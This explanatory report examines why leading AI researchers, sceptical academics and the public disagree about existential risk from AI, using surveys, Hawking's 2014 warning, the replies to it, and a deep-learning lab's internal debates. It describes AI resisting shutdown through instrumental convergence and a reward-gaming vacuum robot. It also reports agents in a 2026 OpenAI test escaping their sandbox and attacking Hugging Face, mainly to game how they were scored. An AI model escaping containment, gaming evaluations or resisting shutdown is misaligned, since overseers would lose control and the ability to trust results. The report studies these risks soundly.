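# Why leading AI researchers, sceptical academics and the public disagree about the risks of AI

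## The question and the three groups

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. People who study AI disagree about how large this risk is, and some doubt that it is worth discussing at all. The disagreement predates today's chatbots. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a poll of experts by the philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) that first appeared in 2014, described some people as worried that superintelligent machines would arrive within a few decades, and others as ignoring the subject or considering it science fiction.

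One popular description of the split is that the most eminent researchers and the general public worry, while the academics in between do not. Numbers that seem to support this are easy to find. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won both the Turing Award (computing's highest honour) and a Nobel Prize, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, most of them at universities, in the summer of 2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, about 3% named existential risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults said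 they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These figures measure different things. Hinton's 10% is an estimate of the probability of extinction. The 3% is the share of researchers who worry about extinction more than any other risk, and the 73% is the share of adults who feel at least some concern about it. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10%, worry most about disinformation, and tell a pollster that she is "somewhat concerned" about human survival. She would agree with Hinton, nearly all the academics and most of the public.

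### Five claims that people run together

Much of the confusion comes from treating "AI is dangerous" as one claim. There are at least five in it:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, is possible.
2. AGI is near, meaning years or a few decades away.
3. AGI, or something more capable that follows it, could escape human control.
4. That loss of control could kill everyone or disempower humanity for good.
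5. The danger deserves priority now, ahead of other problems and other harms from AI.

Someone can accept that AGI is possible without having a settled view on when it will arrive. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that only 3.9% thought AGI could not be built, but 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 52.4% thought it still needed a fundamental breakthrough. That sample is too small to represent the field. In a far larger survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and the rest took neither side. The survey did not define AGI, so some of that disagreement may be about what the term means.

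People who believe in AGI do not necessarily fear it. Only 5% of the researchers who called AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want) as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not believe in it. The believers were also much more likely to say that the world should develop AI as quickly as possible.

The usual argument for the claim about control starts with how AI systems are made. Developers train a modern system by rewarding results they can measure, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. What they can measure may differ from what they want, so a capable system may end up with a goal that nobody intended. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on, gains resources and keeps people from changing the goal. For example, a machine that proves theorems and a machine that sells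 shoes both fail if somebody unplugs them. The tendency of very different goals to give a capable system the same sub-goals is called instrumental convergence. The essay *The Basic AI Drives* is an early source for the idea, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still cites it. A system with these sub-goals would resist correction even without malice, and its operators might be unable to stop it if it planned, hacked and persuaded much better than they did.

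People who find this convincing can now point to a real incident from July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to work out how the test scored them and get around it. This is decent evidence that AI systems can pursue goals their makers did not intend, but much weaker evidence that people would be unable to correct them, since OpenAI discovered the agents and moved to contain them.

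For anyone who accepts that AGI is possible, each of the next three claims depends on the one before, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives by 2045, a 20% chance that people lose control of it if it does, and a 50% chance that such a loss would be fatal or permanent. Her estimate of the risk by this route is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5%. A colleague who agrees on the last figure, but gives AGI only a 10% chance by 2045 and is certain that nobody could control it, also gets 5% (0.1 × 1 × 0.5). Two people can therefore report the same risk while disagreeing about how likely AGI is by 2045 and whether anyone could control it.

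Conversely, people who agree on the probability can disagree about what deserves attention. Suppose two researchers, Ana and Tom, agree on every step of the first calculation and both put the risk at 5%. Ana thinks a 5% chance of human extinction outranks anything else her field could work on, and she signs open letters and tells journalists so. Tom thinks that nobody can do useful safety work on a machine that nobody has designed yet, and that fake videos and biased hiring software are hurting people this year. He writes an article calling the talk of extinction a distraction. A pollster who asked them for a probability would record the same answer from both, but one who asked for their greatest worry would count Ana as a believer and Tom as a sceptic.

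They have a real disagreement about what research can achieve and how to weigh present harms against future ones, and no discovery about the nature of intelligence would be enough to settle it.

### Who belongs to which group

In this comparison, leading researchers are holders of the field's top awards, its most cited authors, and senior staff of the frontier laboratories, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) that build the most capable systems. These qualifications differ, since a prize may reward work from decades ago, while a laboratory manager sees systems before the public does and has a salary, and usually shares, that depend on them. Evan Hubinger, who is included because he leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10%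 chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

Sceptical academics are university researchers in AI, cognitive science and neighbouring disciplines who hold that existential risk from AI is remote, ill-defined or a distraction. This report defines leading researchers by their rank, whatever they believe, but defines sceptical academics by their opinions. It would therefore be circular to use the sceptical group as evidence that academics are sceptical. Finding out whether "the middle" is unworried requires looking at working researchers in general, including those who are worried.

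The groups also overlap. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is a professor at New York University and rejects the fear of extinction, so he is both a leading researcher and a sceptical academic. Bengio is also a professor, but he is among the most prominent people warning of the danger. Opinion also varies inside the laboratories. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after working there and at OpenAI, wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well and were racing anyway.

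Laboratory staff and people who publish conference papers are different populations, although news reports often call both "AI researchers". AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers since 2016, draws its respondents from people who publish at leading AI venues. Its latest survey is *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the surveyors think their sample probably contains too few people from frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at such venues. In O'Donovan and colleagues' sample, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Both surveys are therefore better guides to the views of ordinary researchers than to those of leading ones.

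The public means the adults who answer national opinion polls, here mostly American and British ones.

For the claimed pattern to hold, worry would have to be common among leading researchers, not just a few famous ones. Ordinary researchers would have to worry less than leading ones when asked the same question, and the public would have to fear roughly the same thing as the experts. There are early reasons to doubt the last two conditions. Katja Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2023 survey round for AI Impacts, found that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. This suggests that many ordinary researchers are worried too. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents.

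### How to tell what people think

Asking for a probability gives the most precise-looking answer. AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The answers can show how far apart people are, which a vaguer question would hide. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%, so anyone who asks a chatbot about the risk may come away thinking researchers agree more than they do. The question has no end date and doesn't specify a cause, so people who fear engineered viruses and people who fear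 rogue machines can give the same answer.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to this whole approach, arguing that it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and masks their uncertainty. Hinton partly agrees. He said "Nobody knows how to estimate it" in the same interview in which he endorsed 10%.

Comparing numbers from different places is riskier still. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates from laboratory insiders, and NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* has another from a panel of experts. Next to the AI Impacts median they look like this:

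| Who | Figure | Probability of what | Time limit and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | over 10% | human extinction | within the next decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
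| Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey | 5% (median) | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date given |
| More than 270 experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative | 10% | over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | within five years, without more safeguards |

A million deaths would be terrible, but that is roughly one eight-thousandth of humanity. The MIT figure and Hubinger's both contain the number ten, but they are unrelated forecasts, and a headline that put them side by side would mislead readers.

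Pollsters more often give people a list or a scale to choose from. This is quick and lets researchers compare large groups, but the people who write the options shape the result. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is less than half of Quinnipiac's 73%, but the two results are compatible because people can reasonably be concerned about a risk they don't consider high. Neither figure measures what people would give up to reduce that risk.

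O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question, so respondents answered in their own words, without a prompt about extinction. The answers show what came to mind first, but not how likely respondents thought it was. Coders then had to sort the answers. They kept "existential risk" (3.4%) apart from "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%), though people who gave any of these answers might have had the same scenario in mind.

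The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it, as did Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A signature shows public support for that priority. The statement gives no probability or date, so someone who puts the risk at 1% can sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at 90%. The list of signatories also leaves out everyone who read the statement and declined to sign.

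Personal statements are the richest evidence and the hardest to generalise from. People can give their reasons and attach conditions, and sometimes they suffer for speaking, as Coxon did. They can also avoid numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and readers will differ on how large a "meaningful" risk is. The people who are heard may also not be representative. The non-profit Palisade Research admitted this about its published interviews with twelve current and former laboratory employees, because it had approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams were over-represented.

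Surveys have the same problem in a milder form. About one in ten people invited to the latest AI Impacts survey replied, and O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 7.6%. In one extreme case, the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard surveyed their audience before it began, using a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question with bands of probability to choose from. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band. The median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed had been 5%. Two years of AI progress and the new wording may explain part of that gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on AI risk.

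## Stephen Hawking's 2014 warning and the replies to it

In the spring of 2014 four scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, to argue that experts were doing too little about the technology's dangers. Stephen Hawking, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, was by far the most famous. Stuart Russell was a computer scientist at Berkeley who had co-written *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook. Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize.

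Hawking, Russell and colleagues published the article twice. An early version, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014), appeared in April and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction was potentially "our worst mistake ever". The version people usually quote, published on 1 May (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014), says "our worst mistake in history". Although the article had four authors, the headline of The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* began with only Hawking's name, and many of the replies were about him.

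### What the four scientists argued

They described recent advances such as self-driving cars, Siri and the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as early products of a technological arms race, and thought the coming decades would probably bring much more. They thought AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, because everything that civilisation offers comes from human intelligence and AI would add to it. They called success in creating AI the biggest event in human history, but warned that "it might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

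Hawking and his co-authors argued that machines could surpass people, because no law of physics stops anyone from arranging matter so that it computes better than a human brain. Such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could repeatedly improve its own design, a process that the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. The result might outsmart financial markets, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, but in the long term on whether anyone can control it.

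They ended by comparing AI to aliens who send a message that they will arrive in a few decades. People would not simply tell the aliens to call when they got here, they said, but humanity was treating AI in roughly this way, because little serious research on the risks took place outside a few non-profit institutes, four of which they named. As Moss (2014) noted, Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on the advisory board of one of the four, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, a fact that the biographical note under the article left out.

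The article claims less than its reputation suggests. It argues that machines smarter than people are possible and that more people should study the risks, but it gives no probability of disaster and no date, apart from the "few decades" in the story about aliens. Its argument about control is the weakest part, because it explains why a far more intelligent machine could get the better of people but not why it would try. The usual answer is instrumental convergence, which Russell and Tegmark used in a longer document soon afterwards, but someone who had read only the newspaper article could still reasonably wonder why a machine would want to hurt anybody.

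### What Hawking told the BBC

Hawking made his most famous statement on the subject seven months later, on 2 December 2014, when asked about his speech equipment. He had motor neurone disease and was starting to use a new system that learned how he thought and suggested his next word. According to BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that primitive forms of AI had already proved very useful, then added: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He said that full AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

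In the remarks that the BBC published, Hawking described the same mechanism as the article. But the article also called for research and said that AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. The BBC remarks include neither that condition nor the call for research. Hawking also described what "would" happen once somebody built the machine, whereas the article described what "could" happen. Anyone who knew only the BBC version would have thought him more certain, and more hostile to AI, than the article suggests.

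The BBC also interviewed Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was less gloomy. Carpenter believed people would stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". He disagreed with Hawking about the odds of destruction but agreed that it was possible, saying nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than humans would help them, ignore them or conceivably destroy them. Fortune (2017) reported that Hawking still held his view in November 2017, when he made much the same prediction to the magazine Wired.

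### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation whose president is Tegmark, released an open letter on AI research on 11 January 2015 (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015). Its first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) in its magazine. The signatories included Hawking, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the three founders of DeepMind.

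The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls the potential benefits of AI huge and recommends research on avoiding "potential pitfalls". Its strongest demand is that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Journalists often treated it as a warning about the end of the world, though the words "extinction" and "superintelligence" do not appear in it. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI*, malachiorion (2015), a journalist who had interviewed the organisers, accused other reporters of misreading the letter on purpose.

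*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the fuller document behind the letter, went further. Its second half covered systems that might one day surpass people at most mental tasks, including machines that resist deactivation and the possibility of runaway self-improvement. It also quoted an AAAI panel of 2008–09 that had found "overall skepticism" about such self-improvement. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that a more than negligible probability of building such systems in the foreseeable future was enough to justify some research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire.

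A researcher could therefore sign the letter while thinking that extinction was a fantasy. The signatures are good evidence that many eminent researchers thought it worth studying how to keep AI reliable and under control, but not that they shared Hawking's fear. Even so, Russell and colleagues reported that some people had called this research agenda "anti-AI", and they "vigorously" contested that description.

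### Would a machine want to harm anyone?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, denied that AI had any of the qualities it would need to be dangerous. He posted his argument about three weeks before Hawking's BBC interview, in response to earlier warnings, but Motherboard contrasted it at the time with warnings from both Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), Brooks explained that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, lets a machine label a picture as a cat without knowing what a cat is. It doesn't give the machine any "intent". He thought iRobot's vacuum cleaner, the Roomba, might have more intention than any other robot in the world. It finds its way round furniture, avoids falling down stairs and circles over a dirty patch until it is clean. But it does not know that people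 exist, and it reacts to them as it would to any other obstacle. A malevolent AI would need to want to do harm, understand people well enough to outwit them, and have hands or other tools to defeat them with. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had only recently managed after more than a century of flight.

This is a serious reply because it attacks a step in the argument, but Hawking and his co-authors had not said that the machine would be malevolent. Russell and colleagues also used a robot vacuum cleaner, one from Russell's textbook, to illustrate a different danger. If the robot is told to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dust container, it can best follow the instruction by dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again, over and over. This robot has no malice, and it need not know that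 people exist any more than the Roomba does. Its designer gave it the wrong instruction. A more capable machine with the wrong instruction would have more ways of carrying it out and, by instrumental convergence, a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Brooks had a better point about competence, since a machine that knows nothing about people cannot outwit them. The Roomba was such a machine, but that shows only how far AI had got by 2014. He predicted that, with spectacular luck, AI would have "the intentionality of a lizard" within 30 years. Twelve years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to find out how a test was scoring them. Brooks could answer that those agents had no intentions in his sense of the word, but then a lack of intentions is less reassuring than he made it sound.

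Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, instead disputed the idea of runaway self-improvement. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, reports that he called the enslavement or destruction of humans by superintelligent machines "purely science fiction". He appealed to the limits of Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power) and to the fact that some problems associated with human intelligence are NP-complete. Every known method for solving all cases of such a problem takes explosively more time as the cases get bigger, so a computer twice as fast may manage only a slightly larger case. This is a good reason to doubt that a machine could improve itself without limit, but a weak reason to think that the limit is close to human ability, because human brains face the same problems and manage with approximate answers.

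### Is it too early to worry?

One reply came from Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, who had earlier taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google. He told a conference in March 2016 that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," according to Fortune (2016).

Ng had given a fuller version in a February 2015 interview, which survives as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. There he accepted that some AI might "turn evil" in hundreds or thousands of years, but he denied that anyone could do useful work on the problem now, just as nobody can usefully fight pollution in Martian cities that do not exist. He also gave a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was distant. Translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far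 worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. He thought job losses were the bigger worry. He was not trying to stop other people from studying the question, and at the 2016 conference he said he didn't object to committees on it as long as he did not have to join one.

Ng's Mars comparison and Hawking's alien comparison lead to opposite conclusions about how early to prepare because they assume different things about how the problem would arrive. A Martian city would fill up slowly, and its inhabitants would notice and know far more about the problem than anyone on Earth does now. The aliens would arrive all at once, when it would be too late to start preparing. Neither comparison is evidence about AI, but the four scientists at least offered self-improvement as a reason to expect a sudden arrival, whereas Ng assumed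 that there would be time to deal with the problem later. Russell and colleagues also had an answer to Ng's claim that there was nothing to work on, since they listed problems that researchers could start on immediately, such as how to design a system that will not try to prevent its own shutdown.

The forecast of "hundreds of years" has also become much harder to defend. Nearly half of the researchers in the small Cybernews survey thought that AGI already existed or was at most two years away. In 2015, it would have been hard to imagine any group of researchers giving that answer.

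In March 2016 the AAAI sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for significant and sustained contributions to the field, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the only question was when "we will achieve" superintelligence, and it included the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field). Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni published the results that September in MIT Technology Review, as evidence that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

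Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, answered Etzioni in the same magazine, MIT Technology Review, with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked respondents when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it threatened humanity. He had then called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that people who expected superintelligence later than that were not worried about it. Russell, one of the most prominent researchers worried about the risk, had himself chosen "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had counted him as evidence that the field was not worried. Dafoe and Russell added that, by the same reasoning, people should ignore climate change.

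They preferred Bostrom's own survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Bostrom had at least asked the relevant question, but the 15% combines outcomes that are merely bad with existential catastrophe, so we can't tell from it how many of these researchers feared extinction.

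In Etzioni's 2016 poll, the great majority of the Fellows who replied thought that superintelligence was at least a generation away, and a quarter thought that it would never come. That would have been a strong answer to anyone who said it was imminent, but neither Hawking's article nor Bostrom had said so. Etzioni later proposed warning signs that AGI was getting close, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, according to the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*. Such a list makes waiting a more reasonable policy, as long as the signs appear early enough for people to act on them.

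### Attacks on the speaker

Other critics mostly objected to the people giving the warnings. After Bill Gates said in January 2015 that he was concerned too, Popular Science stated its main objection in the title of its response, *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015). The line beneath the title described the general obsession with superintelligence as getting "bigger, and dumber". Brooks complained about "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". In the interview with Ng, the reporter, not Ng, described Hawking and Musk as unfamiliar with current technology. Ng's quoted answers were about the technology and the timescale. Etzioni's article had included a harsher remark from an anonymous AAAI Fellow, who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. Etzioni apologised for it in his response to Dafoe and Russell.

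Some critics replied to Hawking with more care. In The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, David Dowe welcomed the fact that someone so "able and credible" had raised the issue, and then discussed it himself.

The best-known insult came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that gives an annual Luddite Award to people it thinks are holding back innovation. In December 2015, ITIF (2015) published ten nominations for that year's award. The first was for "alarmists" touting an AI apocalypse, "even including respected luminaries such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking". After a month-long public vote, ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the alarmists had won. Its president, Robert Atkinson, regretted that Musk and Hawking had contributed to "feverish hand-wringing". Bolton (2016) reported in *'Artificial intelligence alarmists' like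 Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* that the foundation also acknowledged that the two men were not really Luddites.

ITIF argued that fear would distract people from the benefits of AI and discourage investment in it. Some researchers shared that concern, and Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015) reported worries that talk of extinction would put off investors and students. But a correct warning can also frighten investors. The concern is a reason to choose words carefully, and it has no bearing on whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Hawking and his co-authors had also described the benefits of AI before the risks. Dafoe and Russell compared this kind of complaint to telling nuclear engineers that they shouldn't study meltdowns because electricity is useful.

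### Did it matter that Hawking was not an AI expert?

It is sometimes fair to discount a claim because the speaker lacks expertise. If Hawking had said that a particular learning algorithm would match human intelligence by 2025, most readers could not have checked the prediction, and his work on quantum gravity would have given them no reason to trust it. His fame also brought his BBC remark far more attention than the same words from an unknown physicist would have received. Readers were entitled to give the claim no extra credit for his fame, but setting aside his authority did not give them evidence against it.

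Expertise also matters more on some questions than on others. In the same post in which he complained about outsiders, Brooks cited an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. They had found no difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions. Brooks took this to mean that "no one knows, they just guess", but he also said that malevolent AI was probably centuries away. If experts only guess about dates, Hawking's lack of expertise does not count against him on that question, and the expertise of Brooks and Ng does little to support "centuries" or "hundreds of years".

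The 2014 article also drew on several kinds of knowledge. Physicists are well placed to judge whether the laws of physics allow something to compute better than a brain. Judging the pace of AI research takes someone like Russell. Nobody in 2014, including the people who built image classifiers, had any experience to help them judge whether people could control a machine more intelligent than themselves.

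The objection that Hawking was not an AI expert fails as an answer to the article mainly because Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, made the same argument. A critic who dismissed Hawking would still have to explain why the argument was wrong. The objection works better against the BBC remark, which Hawking made alone and in starker terms, but it still does not answer the argument about self-improvement.

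Russell's credentials do not prove him right either, since Brooks, Ng and Etzioni were also experts and disagreed with him. Russell liked to recall that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is one case, and people remember it because Rutherford was wrong. AI researchers have also made the opposite mistake by promising far more than they could deliver. When experts disagree, a reader has to examine their arguments, or at least find out how many experts are on each side.

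### Scott Alexander's list

In May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander published *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex. He recalled that people used to tell him only "random Internet crackpots" worried about AI and, after Hawking, Gates and Musk spoke up, that no real experts did. He thought journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, including Ng and LeCun, so he listed ten living researchers who worried about AI, plus Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

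David McAllester, whose work influenced the chess computer Deep Blue, thought machines would inevitably learn to design better versions of themselves, and called this an "incredibly dangerous scenario". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected AI to pass human level in the mid-2020s and its risks to become practically important after that. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial, error and reward), said future AIs "will not be under our control".

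One worried AI researcher is enough to refute the claim that no real AI researcher was worried, and Alexander named several. His list can't show how common the worry was, because he picked people for their opinions and did not count the equally eminent researchers who disagreed. His ten would be half of the living researchers who met his standard of eminence if there were 20, but 5% if there were 200.

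His test of opinion was also loose. He accepted anyone with strong views about "a near-term singularity and/or extreme risk", where the singularity is the point at which machines start improving themselves beyond human understanding. People could therefore qualify by expecting superintelligence soon, even if they looked forward to it. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for example, welcomed intelligent robots as humanity's evolutionary heirs. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London was also on the list, because of a forthcoming book that treated superintelligence as both a threat and an opportunity. Yet when Imperial responded to Hawking's BBC remark, Ingram presented Shanahan as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook".

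One commenter on the blog objected that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI research. Alexander answered that nobody could combine this objection with the one about Hawking, because anyone who rejects worried experts as biased and worried outsiders as ignorant has "ruled out ever trusting anyone". Another commenter replied that both groups might be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but people who choose a career in AI may have other biases, including a wish to believe that their work is harmless, so the sceptical experts would lose some of their authority as well.

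Alexander also claimed that the two camps barely disagreed, and that both wanted a few bright people to start preliminary work without panic or bans. A good deal of evidence supports this. LeCun and Etzioni had both signed the open letter. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom journalists often quoted as a voice of calm, doubted that a virtual receptionist could lead to a machine that took over the world, but thought that even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified work in advance.

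Alexander's account does not fit everyone. Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time", which does not suggest that he wanted preliminary research. Alexander also recognised one serious disagreement, over whether AI might improve so suddenly that people would need to have solved the problem beforehand. Ng's comparison with Mars holds only if this could not happen, and the comparison with aliens holds only if it could. In 2015 neither side had evidence that could settle the question.

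## How dismissal worked inside a deep-learning laboratory, 2013 to 2016

The replies to Hawking were public, but David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, heard what researchers said to each other. He arrived there in 2013 as a Master's student under Yoshua Bengio, whose group was one of the few in the world working on deep learning. He had first learned about deep learning a few months earlier from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures, which convinced him that human-level AI was a couple of decades away rather than a century.

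Krueger already worried that such a machine could wipe out humanity, and he wanted to know why the experts did not. He thought they might have good reasons, might look forward to machines replacing people, or might never have thought about the question. By his account, most had never thought about it, though a few did welcome the replacement.

The first time Krueger remembers the subject coming up was over drinks, when a labmate asked the table what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger answered that it would eat the Earth and that anything after that was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that the AI would probably want to spread through the universe and would find better uses for the matter in the Earth and its inhabitants, but he doesn't think he convinced anyone. His listeners had heard the conclusion before the argument, and in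 an especially strange form, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a careful version.

### Sixty-six replies

In 2014, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense philosophical book that carefully argued that machines might come to far surpass people and that this could end in extinction. Krueger recalls that newspapers spread a simplified version and that virtually all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation. Bengio said that people were reading too much science fiction. He played down the danger on Radio-Canada and told his group's mailing list about the appearance, adding an article about the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015.

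Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, though not entirely. He thought the research document behind the letter lacked urgency, and he quoted its warning that a system pursuing a task would rationally avoid being switched off. He pointed out that nobody had yet designed a satisfactory shutdown button for such a system. He argued that political change mattered even more than research, because competing companies and countries would take the immediate benefits of powerful AI regardless of the long-term risk.

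Krueger wrote 21 of the thread's 66 replies and Bengio wrote 11. Bengio was a famous professor and Krueger a Master's student, so that many replies show that Bengio was not simply brushing him off. People in the group also argued about the subject in person around that time. Krueger thought the arguments against him were poor, and he best remembers Bengio's remark that whales have bigger brains than humans but are not superintelligent. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that a big enough computer must be intelligent, but it doesn't address what would happen if a machine were intelligent. Krueger does not say which of these points Bengio was answering.

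### How far to trust Krueger

Krueger is a campaigner recalling his own side of an argument. *David Scott Krueger*, his member profile at the Quebec AI institute Mila, lists "advocacy" among the ways he tries to reduce the risk of extinction. Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger thinks extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course. He also initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed in 2023. He therefore has reason to enjoy telling a story in which colleagues laughed at him and later signed his statement.

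Parts of Krueger's account rest on records. He kept the text of his first email, for example, but admits that he does not remember the conversation over drinks very well. He remembers the article that Bengio circulated as a criticism of the open letter, but the records suggest otherwise. His email quotes the article's author admitting to having underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, and those words come from Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). That article accused reporters of misreading the letter, which it called "remarkably even-handed". If this was the article, Bengio was objecting to the panic and not to the research agenda, which he had himself signed.

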